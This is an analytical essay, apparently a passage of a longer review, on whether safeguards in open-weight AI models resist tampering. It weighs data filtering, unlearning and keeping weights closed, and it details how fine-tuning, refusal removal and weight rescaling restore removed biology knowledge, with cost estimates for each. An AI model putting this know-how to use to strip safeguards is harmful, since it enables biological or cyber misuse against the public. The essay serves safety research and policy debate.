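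Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the first article in a series on why biological attacks are rare, reports that bioweapons are hard to make and that near-term AI may not change this as much as people expect. They are also poor weapons for most purposes, because an attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads. These points suggest the danger is smaller than it looks, but they do little to support tamper resistance, because the laboratory work is just as difficult whether or not the model has a safeguard.

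The other costs of a biological attack may even weaken the case for partial protection. According to the essay, people who can pay to make and weaponise a biological agent may not care about another $10,000, while those costs may already stop people with small budgets. On this reasoning, the price of fine-tuning stops only people who could afford everything else but not fine-tuning, and there may be few of them. The reasoning does not apply to people who give up at the first refusal without working out a budget, and the case for partial protection relies mostly on stopping them.

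### Sharing a broken model

The cost per attacker is lower if one person removes the safeguard and publishes the altered model, because everyone else then pays only to download and run it. If breaking a safeguard costs $10,000 and 1,000 people use the altered model, each person's share is $10. Keeping the share at $10,000 would require a safeguard that costs $10 million to break, which is about what Evo 2 cost to train. The retraining ceiling rules this out for a model of that size.

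Makers of secure chips can limit this problem. Semiconductor Engineering's *What makes a chip tamper proof* explains that each unit should have its own secret keys, so that cracking one device does not reveal the secrets of the others. Published weights lack this protection because every copy is identical.

Özcan and colleagues report that people already share models with their refusals removed, including hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss. Refusals block many harmless requests, so many people want these models. Far fewer would want a model with a restored weapons capability, and attackers would have little reason to share one, but someone who restored the capability for legitimate research, or to show that it could be done, might publish the model. The sharing argument is therefore strong for safeguards that work by refusal and weaker for those that remove knowledge, though a single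 published model would be enough to make the capability available to others.

Sites that host models can take down altered copies. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, because there are so many models and testing each one takes computing power. Better tools could let a host find the descendants of a dangerous model without testing each one for dangerous knowledge. Researchers can already reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights alone, and developers can build in a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model. But watermarks are still hard to make both robust and unnoticeable, and takedowns never reach every copy.

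Even partial takedowns can raise the cost per user. If they cut the number of users from 1,000 to 20, each person's share of the $10,000 spent removing a model's safeguards would rise from $10 to $500. Amateurs, who depend on search and working download links, are the most likely to be put off.

### How much delay is enough

The essay's author accepts that safeguards are best understood as a way to gain time, and chose three years only as an example. A shorter goal is easier to reach. To keep the cost of breaking a safeguard above $10,000 for one year, that cost would need to be $14,000 today if it falls at the slow rate, or $42,000 at the fast one. Whether falling costs defeat tamper resistance then depends on how long the other defences need.

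*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, suggests that even without safeguards we would have about six months' warning of dangerous open models, because the best closed models have stayed about that far ahead of the best open ones for several years. The post makes this point about AI systems seizing power, where well-controlled closed models could help with the response. Six months is very little time to prepare for biological misuse, however. In its spring 2026 review, NTI was still reporting the first serious bipartisan US bill to require screening of DNA orders, and companies would not have to comply until it passed.

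A safeguard that extended that warning by a year or two would be worth having. If a safeguard costs $42,000 to break at release and no one posts a better attack, the cost of breaking it would stay above $10,000 for one year at the fast rate and for more than four years at the slow rate.

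## Keeping hazardous material out of training data

In their developers' own tests, filtered models have resisted fine-tuning longer than any others, which is why the argument about falling costs starts from them. Supporters of filtering say this is because an attacker has to teach a filtered model the material it never saw, whereas knowledge that a model has but hides can be uncovered. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper, who helped lead the best-known experiment, said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

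### Ignorance and concealment

Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, add that pretraining builds useful and dangerous skills together, and that a finished model isn't organised so that a developer can remove one without the other. O'Brien and colleagues think suppressing knowledge after training could work, at best, where people reach the model only through an interface the developer monitors, which isn't the case for open-weight models.

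The argument shows that an attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing material, but not how much teaching it needs. A Spanish speaker who has never studied Italian will probably learn it much faster than someone who speaks only Finnish. Similarly, a filtered model has still learned ordinary biology and chemistry and how scientific papers are written. Only experiments can show how much that helps it learn the missing material.

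### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data in two stages so that the check that needed more computation would run on few documents. They had a large language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and software then searched every training document for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further review, as a news story that mentioned a pathogen once would. The rest went to a small classifier, which they had trained on about 198,000 examples to tell hazardous papers from ordinary biology and other text.

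The classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent as much computing power as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training data, and one was trained on unfiltered data for comparison. For the most heavily filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. Many of those must have been harmless. The model's general ability did not visibly suffer, though O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

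A model can score 46 per cent on the multiple-choice test WMDP-bio by always picking the longest answer, so the original test was a poor measure of what a model doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could guess from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also used a version that hides the choices and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. Models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on that version, but circuit-breaking worked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions.

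The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning on hazardous documents as the models with post-training defences. The team trained each model on the documents twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and had done badly in outside tests. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

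O'Brien and colleagues were cautious about whether resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is enough against deliberate attacks, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost. They thought the training material might be harder to get. WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and a dataset of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. The experiment gave the attacker a finished dataset, so it provides little evidence of how much protection that difficulty adds.

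Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, also published a filtering study in August 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its filtering also reduced harmful capabilities while maintaining beneficial ones. A second team's similar result makes it less likely that the Deep Ignorance result depended on one particular keyword list. Most of the detailed evidence on how well filtered language models resist fine-tuning still comes from O'Brien and colleagues and from Rathi and Radford.

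### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents means either discarding useful text or letting hazardous fragments through. Models can learn from fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a little of it. Rathi and Radford instead labelled individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

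Removing tokens preserved more of the model's general biology ability than removing documents, for the same loss of medical ability. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. When Rathi and Radford tried to restore the medical knowledge by fine-tuning, filtering was ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method.

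Rathi and Radford also found that models trained on data filtered token by token learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on unfiltered data. This result bears on the common worry that a model may need to understand a danger in order to refuse to help with it. Other researchers had found that language models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach to handle toxic requests. At least for factual subjects, though, a developer may be able to filter the training data and still teach the model to refuse.

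### Where filtering does little

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit-breaking still mostly could not answer correctly, which is the best reason to use both methods. But when the team fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination.

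O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right text could read it, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a test in which one paragraph contains the answer, but less so for combining many papers or finding out why a procedure failed, where a capable assistant could help a person who already has the documents.

Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that another team's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model can't reconstruct a fact about a virus without the few documents that contain it, but can pick up rudeness or willingness to help with a crime almost anywhere. If they are right, data filtering can't replace work on refusals for harms such as harassment or fraud,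 which need little specialist knowledge.

Even for technical subjects, results have varied. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, but its researchers judged the filtering ineffective after studying the worst that fine-tuning could do to the model. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a filter matter a great deal. Developers rarely publish those details, including how much text they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's filter was too narrow or the method works less well on a stronger model. This is a serious gap, because gpt-oss is much closer to the models people worry about than anything in the Deep Ignorance experiments, where O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on WMDP-bio.

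Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject to filter. A programmer who learns to find memory errors in order to fix them has learned most of what an intruder needs to find them. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Rathi and Radford separated medicine from the closely related field of biology, but much of medicine has its own vocabulary, such as drug names and diagnoses, whereas attackers and defenders of software read and write the same code. A filter strict enough to remove offensive skill could also remove much of what makes a model useful to programmers.

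Filtering is also harder at scale. Web text comes in many languages, and a keyword list built from English papers will miss the same facts in other languages. Larger models may also learn more from the few hazardous documents that slip through, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models need stricter filters. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and fixing it then means starting again.

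### Models of proteins and genomes

Developers have relied on filtering most heavily for models trained on biological sequences instead of text. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, call it the "de facto mitigation of choice" for models trained on genetic sequences. These models don't converse with users, so training them to refuse requests makes little sense.

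*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) reports that 50 steps of fine-tuning, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor, restored an ability that filtering was meant to exclude from the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The fine-tuning data contained relatives of the excluded viruses, and the model generalised from them. The research paper behind that article, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), adds that the released model may already contain some relevant signals, which a simple statistical probe can read without fine-tuning. Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the ability filtering had removed.

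In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained ESM-2 models with and without viral proteins. These models learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. The team trained them at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed 0.11 per cent of the entries, and the widest, which also took out close relatives of viral proteins, removed 4.8 per cent.

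Filtering the training data made models of every size worse at filling in viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. On a harder test, predicting how mutations alter a protein, the unfiltered model improved a good deal between the smallest and largest sizes. A filtered model made only 36 per cent of that improvement on viral proteins, but 99 per cent on other proteins.

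The average effect of filtering hides large differences between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the lost ability to fill in viral sequences. For the family that includes influenza, filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. In general, performance fell most on the families that the unfiltered model handled best. A developer who looked only at the average could believe a filter had removed an ability that was weak to begin with.

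The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size at filling in sequences. The dollar figures below use the team's price of $4 an hour for a high-end graphics processor. The team reported a dollar range only for the largest model, and the other figures are calculated from the same rate.

| Model size (parameters) | Computation to recover (billion billion operations) | Approximate cost |
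|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The cost of removing the safeguard rose faster than model size. Larger models learned more from each step, but this was outweighed by how much further behind filtering had left them. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, size grew 20-fold and cost grew between 32- and 83-fold, which gives a k of about 1.2 to 1.5 in the formula from the argument about falling costs. That is better than the 0.9 that Glarou and Jaggi's measurements implied for document filtering in language models. If the trend continued to 40 billion parameters, the size of the larger Evo 2, removing the safeguard would cost roughly $1,000 to $4,000. That is still below the $10,000 threshold, and it is a projection to a model 13 times the size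 of the largest one tested.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. They also tried only one kind of attack, and cheaper ones may exist. Their cost estimate excludes the work of finding suitable data, which is reasonable for proteins because most sequences are public. Using similar arithmetic for Deep Ignorance, they estimate that a single 10,000-step run costs about $50, a quarter of the $200 estimate, assuming the attacker already has the documents and the skill.

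People may soon need less skill to undo data filtering. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, one way language models raise biosecurity risk is by helping people remove safeguards from open biological models, and those safeguards are often data filtering.

### Why removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

Even a perfect filter would not settle how quickly a model could later learn the removed material. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati and colleagues, October 2026) analyses this question using mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. If a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and honestly reports the result, you learn the outcome from the report, so the report and the toss share one bit of information. If the friend always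 says "heads", you learn nothing about the toss, and they share zero bits.

If a developer removes every hazardous document before training, the finished weights have zero mutual information with the removed data, because they would be the same whichever hazardous documents had been in the original data. Rosati and colleagues prove that zero mutual information alone cannot guarantee that an attacker must start from scratch. A model with a single weight, a, is enough to show why.

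The input x is either +1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model answers a × x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it answers 0 to everything and reveals nothing about the right answer. The attacker's error is:

error = ½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the slope of this error is −1. One training step with a step size of 1 subtracts the slope from a, which moves a to 1 and makes every answer right. The released model had learned nothing about the task, but one step was enough because its input was already in a form that made the task easy. Knowledge of ordinary biology could similarly make hazardous biology easy for a filtered language model to learn.

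The reverse can happen too. In another toy case, Rosati and colleagues train a one-parameter model on a single harmful example, then on harmless ones that shrink its effect. With a step size of 0.5, the harmful example moves the parameter from 0 to 0.5 or −0.5, depending on its label, and three harmless steps reduce that to 0.0625 or −0.0625. The sign still reveals the label, so no information is lost, but relearning has further to go. The amount of information in a model and the time it takes to relearn can therefore change independently.

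A small experiment with a real model, BERT-Tiny, provides some evidence against the idea that never learning is safer than unlearning. Rosati and colleagues trained the model to recognise certain kinds of news story and then removed the ability. Relearning it took 252 steps on average. A copy that had never had this training took only 75, and a model with random weights had not succeeded after 1,000. The comparison is imperfect, because the copy was also much worse at the other news categories and BERT's original training may have included similar text. Still, the result suggests that general pretraining can supply most of what a model needs to learn a new skill.

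### A second look at the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues also tested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They rescaled the models' weights without changing the models' answers, much as they had in their earlier work on curvature. How much attention a language model gives each earlier word depends on a score, which it computes by multiplying two sets of numbers called queries and keys. If a query is 2 and a key is 3, the score is 6. Multiplying every query by 8 and dividing every key by 8 gives 16 and 0.375, and the score is still 6. But the slope for the key is now eight times steeper, so each training step moves the key eight times as far, and each unit of movement changes the score eight times as much. A step on the key therefore has 64 times its former effect, while a step on the query has a 64th. The rescaling takes one pass over the weights and needs no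 data.

They fine-tuned four versions on WMDP-bio questions, with three runs of 293 updates for each. They used a factor of 8 to make the filtered model train faster and a factor of 1/24 to make the unfiltered one train slower. The table gives average accuracy on the 1,173 training questions and on 100 held-out questions, and the typical number of updates before training accuracy first reached 60 per cent.

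| Version | Training questions (%) | Held-out questions (%) | Updates to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed by rewriting | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up by rewriting | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

The rewritten filtered model scored 69.3 per cent on the training questions, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9 per cent. The slowed unfiltered model took longer to reach 60 per cent than the filtered one. Early in the paper, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning of how the weights were written down. In their discussion, they more carefully limit the claim to these runs and this budget, and say the result counts against information removal as a guarantee, not against filtering as a useful measure.

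The results support only the narrower claim. The rewritten filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered model on held-out questions, at 54.0 against 60.0 per cent, and these questions show better than training questions whether a model has learned the subject. With 100 held-out questions and three runs, the six-point gap could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because nobody sped up the unfiltered model's learning. Rosati and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by the version of the model that learns fastest. By that standard, a fair test would compare the fastest filtered version with the fastest unfiltered one.

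The attack also used different training material, 1,172 short questions instead of the 305 million tokens of scientific text in O'Brien and colleagues' original attack. Training directly on exam questions teaches a model how the exam works as well as what it covers. Rosati and colleagues drew on a pool of 1,273 questions without the screening that had left O'Brien and colleagues with 868. The filtered model as released ended at 45 per cent on held-out questions, about what picking the longest answer would score. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore reflect test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology. The filter in this set-up had also delayed the attacker by only about 25 updates before any rewriting, so the rewriting had little resistance to remove.

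Despite these weaknesses, the figure of 10,000 steps still isn't a general measure of how well the filtered model resists tampering. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that tests like theirs can't rule out better attacks, and said better ones were likely. To measure how much filtering helps, someone would need to attack the filtered model and its unfiltered twin with the best settings and the best rewriting for each, run for the full 10,000 steps if necessary, and score both on questions that can't be answered by guessing.

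The rewriting leaves all of a filtered model's answers unchanged, so it doesn't affect what the model knows at release. A person who downloads the model and asks about hazardous biology, without fine-tuning it or supplying documents, still gets an uninformed answer.

### Between filtering and unlearning

Some methods aim to produce a model that never learned a subject, without having to filter the training data perfectly. In one, a developer makes a trained model unlearn the subject, then trains a fresh model to imitate it. The new model should not inherit the old model's hidden knowledge, because that knowledge is in the old model's weights and not in its answers. Rathi and Radford describe work by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which a model made this way could match one trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that work tested only models of up to 500 million parameters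 and attacks of up to 500 steps. Training a second model is also a large expense at the sizes that matter most.

Another method, gradient routing, confines what the model learns from hazardous text during pretraining to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. Rathi and Radford note that it might tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once those parameters specialise in virology, for example, the model may tend to store unlabelled virology there as well. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run also produces two models. The developer could offer the complete one to vetted laboratories and publish the one without those parameters. As with filtering, there is still the question of how quickly someone could teach the subject back to the published model.

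DETER also belongs in this middle ground, since it combines filtering with suppression during training. In Glarou and Jaggi's measurements, the effort needed to remove it grew fastest with size. A simpler addition to filtering did not work. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology into the last phase of training, hoping that a model trained on false facts would be harder to retrain than one that lacked the facts. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

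### A rival or the strongest form

If tamper resistance means making a safeguard in the weights harder to undo, filtering is a form of it, and so far the best-supported one. Filtering outperformed circuit-breaking by more than ten times in the Deep Ignorance tests and a leading unlearning method by ten times in Rathi and Radford's. It also survived harmless fine-tuning, which most refusal training does not. These results are evidence against the view that tamper resistance in general is hopeless.

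Filtering training data tends to compete with post-training defences for funding. A university group can download an 8-billion-parameter model and try a new post-training defence on it in a few weeks. Testing a filter requires training a model from scratch, usually more than once, and using it on a leading model requires the developer's agreement before pretraining starts. A funder who supports filtering therefore pays for large training runs and for influence over developers. Post-training research costs less and can protect a model that already exists, but its defences have repeatedly failed when outsiders tested them.

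Filtered models and TAR models also share a weakness, since both learn faster after someone rewrites their weights. Research on attacks and fair comparisons helps with both approaches, and it would be a mistake to fund filtering without also funding attempts to undo it.

The value of a filter depends heavily on whether an attacker can get the missing material elsewhere. A filter could hold for some time against laboratory knowledge that few people have written down, because an attacker would have to find a source for it before retraining the model. For proteins, Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing ability for under $80 with data anyone can download. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the hazardous data or to the models themselves. Their results give some support for controlling data, because a model trained without one family of viruses gained little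 skill with it from the others. It is too late to control access to sequences that are already public, so the remaining option is to restrict who can get the models.

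## Keeping the most capable weights closed

Researchers have cheaply undone most published defences once they had the weights, at least on the small models they could afford to test. One response is to publish only models that would do little harm with every safeguard removed, and to keep more capable ones on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch how people use them, close accounts and replace a faulty version. CBS News reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it could learn this partly because the model ran on its own systems. A developer of open weights would probably not have found out. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards.

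The argument for keeping weights closed applies only to models above some capability threshold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists among the benefits of openness a New Zealand broadcaster's speech models for the Māori language and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone without a signal. No plausible threshold would affect either of them. The dispute is over the few models near the frontier and who sets the threshold.

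### Anthropic and the July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was weighing action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). CBS News counted more than 70 companies behind it, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

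The signatories oppose prohibition, though they accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in open models that would stay hidden in closed ones, and that a handful of closed providers would become single points of failure.

Google and OpenAI signed, though both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only one of the three still defending the business model they share. Nvidia, by contrast, has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that people use to run them, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort.

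Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he said open models may carry a higher risk of cyber and biological attacks, since developers can hardly monitor or guard them and can't withdraw them. He proposed mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, which should show whether open weights add risk.

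Amodei also disputed the letter's claim about defenders. He fears that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years at best.

The two sides are closer than the coverage suggested, but they disagree about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants evidence before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm may be reasonable when a maker can recall its product, but a model with published weights stays in circulation even after it has caused harm. Amodei's proposal is also incomplete, because he names no test result that should keep a model's weights private. He concedes that testing would work only if it were global and included the Chinese government. According to Mozilla, by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

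### Partial access

A developer can offer forms of access between full publication and a chat window. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, the American company behind the open-weight model Inkling, proposes choosing at each step the most open form of access that the evidence supports.

Staged release means widening access gradually, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues value it because it lets a developer notice unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. But how customers use a monitored, filtered service is poor evidence of what people will do with the weights once there is no monitoring or filter. The stages also can't last long if rivals are about to publish something equivalent, and Thinking Machines adds that they must move fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

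With vetted access, a developer gives selected users, such as security teams, a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. The developer needs a fair way to tell defenders from attackers, and each user it approves could misuse or leak the model. Defenders it has not yet vetted still face the ordinary guardrails, like those that blocked Hugging Face's investigation.

Hosted fine-tuning services, such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, let customers adapt a developer's model without receiving the weights. The developer can inspect the training data and test the altered model before anyone uses it. But inspecting the data is unreliable, since even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and Casper and colleagues note that several published tampering attacks used such services. Customers also have to send their data to the developer, which rules out hosted fine-tuning for some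 of the organisations that most want open weights.

A developer could also split the model, publishing most of its layers and running the rest on a server. Every answer would need both parts, so the developer could still cut off an account, while researchers could study the published layers. This would be awkward to use, because each token would have to wait for the network and the user's copy would stop working whenever the server did. If the withheld part is small, users may be able to train a substitute by recording its inputs and outputs, and if it is large, the result is close to an ordinary closed model.

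### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers who publish weights need a way to decide which ones to release, and without reliable tamper resistance they have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation FAR.AI, use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards, and they have published tools for measuring it. If a model is not dangerous enough to matter without its safeguards, the developer can publish it even if those safeguards are easy to remove.

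OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed the larger model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a seven-figure computing budget, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least 5,000 times the estimated $200 cost of the attack on filtered models.

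Refusal rates fell close to zero, and the model did no worse on a general science test. To judge its biology capability, the team compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level. At that level, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

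Extra training on 264 hacking-competition challenges barely improved the model's cybersecurity skills, and its gain on the hardest challenges was within the margin of error. No model, o3 included, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that training on a single subject did not fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

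Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available in open models, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it. They had not given the rival open models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Someone with a million dollars might restore them. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. Even so, the test was unusually demanding because the researchers attacked the model with OpenAI's own training methods.

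Thinking Machines released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to find the worst it could do. FAR.AI tested for weapons and cybersecurity risks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that some tests used versions with refusals suppressed. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The model card does not include the dangerous-capability scores behind this conclusion, so readers can check much less than in OpenAI's case.

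Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, for instance because it accepts images and sound or is easy to customise. Its size makes casual misuse harder, since even the compressed version needs about 600 gigabytes of graphics memory. But people can rent machines with that much memory, and commercial services already host the model. The company advises businesses to run a separate filter alongside Inkling, but people who want to misuse the model can leave the filter out.

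### When every release moves the baseline

Both companies relied mainly on a marginal-risk test. They asked how much danger a release would add to what people could already download. This is a sensible question because withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one, but asking it repeatedly causes problems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most dangerous open model scores 40 on a test of hazardous ability, and developers count an increase of up to five points as marginal. If each new model scores four points higher than the last, the next ten all pass, though the fifth scores 60 and the tenth scores 80. If a model that scores 60 can seriously help a novice, the fifth release reaches that score with the same small increase as the rest.

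The baseline set by existing open models has risen in practice. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that included Qwen3 Thinking, from July 2025, which scores about 146 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. A year later, the open models in Inkling's model card included Kimi K2.6, which scores about 152. A new model could therefore seem ordinary in 2026 even if it would have been unusually capable among the open models of 2025.

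The least careful developer can also set the baseline for everyone. The Decoder reports that British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits and offensive cyber operations. If a release is judged only by the risk it adds to models already available, a release like that makes the next one easier to justify.

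Wallace and colleagues urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of small steps could carry open models to high or critical levels. An absolute ceiling such as OpenAI's High level would prevent this, but only among developers who accept it. Once a rival publishes a model above the ceiling, developers can again argue that a similar release adds little risk, and a cautious developer who holds back loses customers without making anyone safer.

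### How far one developer's restraint goes

The most serious objection to closure is that if one capable developer publishes its weights, everyone else's restraint protects only against abilities that the open model still lacks. The value of that protection depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind the frontier since January, a gap of eight points on its index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch analysis had put the lag at three months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch. Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far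 Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between an open model's release and the earlier release of the first public closed model to match its score.

| Measured by | What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
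| Barry | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General capability, Amazon Ergo at release in December 2026 | 175 days |

A lag of two to seven months is short, and on cyber tasks it has shrunk. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, and according to The Decoder, it has warned that defenders now have less time to prepare. The trend in general capability is less clear. Raschka put the lag at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026.

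General scores may understate the gap in dangerous skills. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's measure, but in the joint government test it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks and failed at the hardest levels of exploit development. Raschka also notes that laboratories may reach a given score privately before release, so their staff and partners may have longer to prepare than the table suggests.

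Keeping the weights closed delays the spread of a dangerous ability by some months. Supporters can fairly say that this is a longer delay than any tested safeguard in the weights has achieved against a competent attacker. Closure also needs no technical breakthrough. But the delay helps only if someone uses it to patch software and prepare other defences outside the model.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same lag. If American developers stopped releasing open models, he argues, the rest of the world would build on Chinese ones, which may be more dangerous. He wants the United States to build better open models with guardrails that are hard to remove, and to share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Such models would also make American proposals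 for joint rules more credible, because the rules would bind both countries. The plan is weakest on the guardrails, because no outside test has yet found any that are this hard to remove.

### Break-ins, copying and concentration

People jailbreak closed models too, and the misuse of Claude shows that determined users make some progress before anyone stops them. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once.

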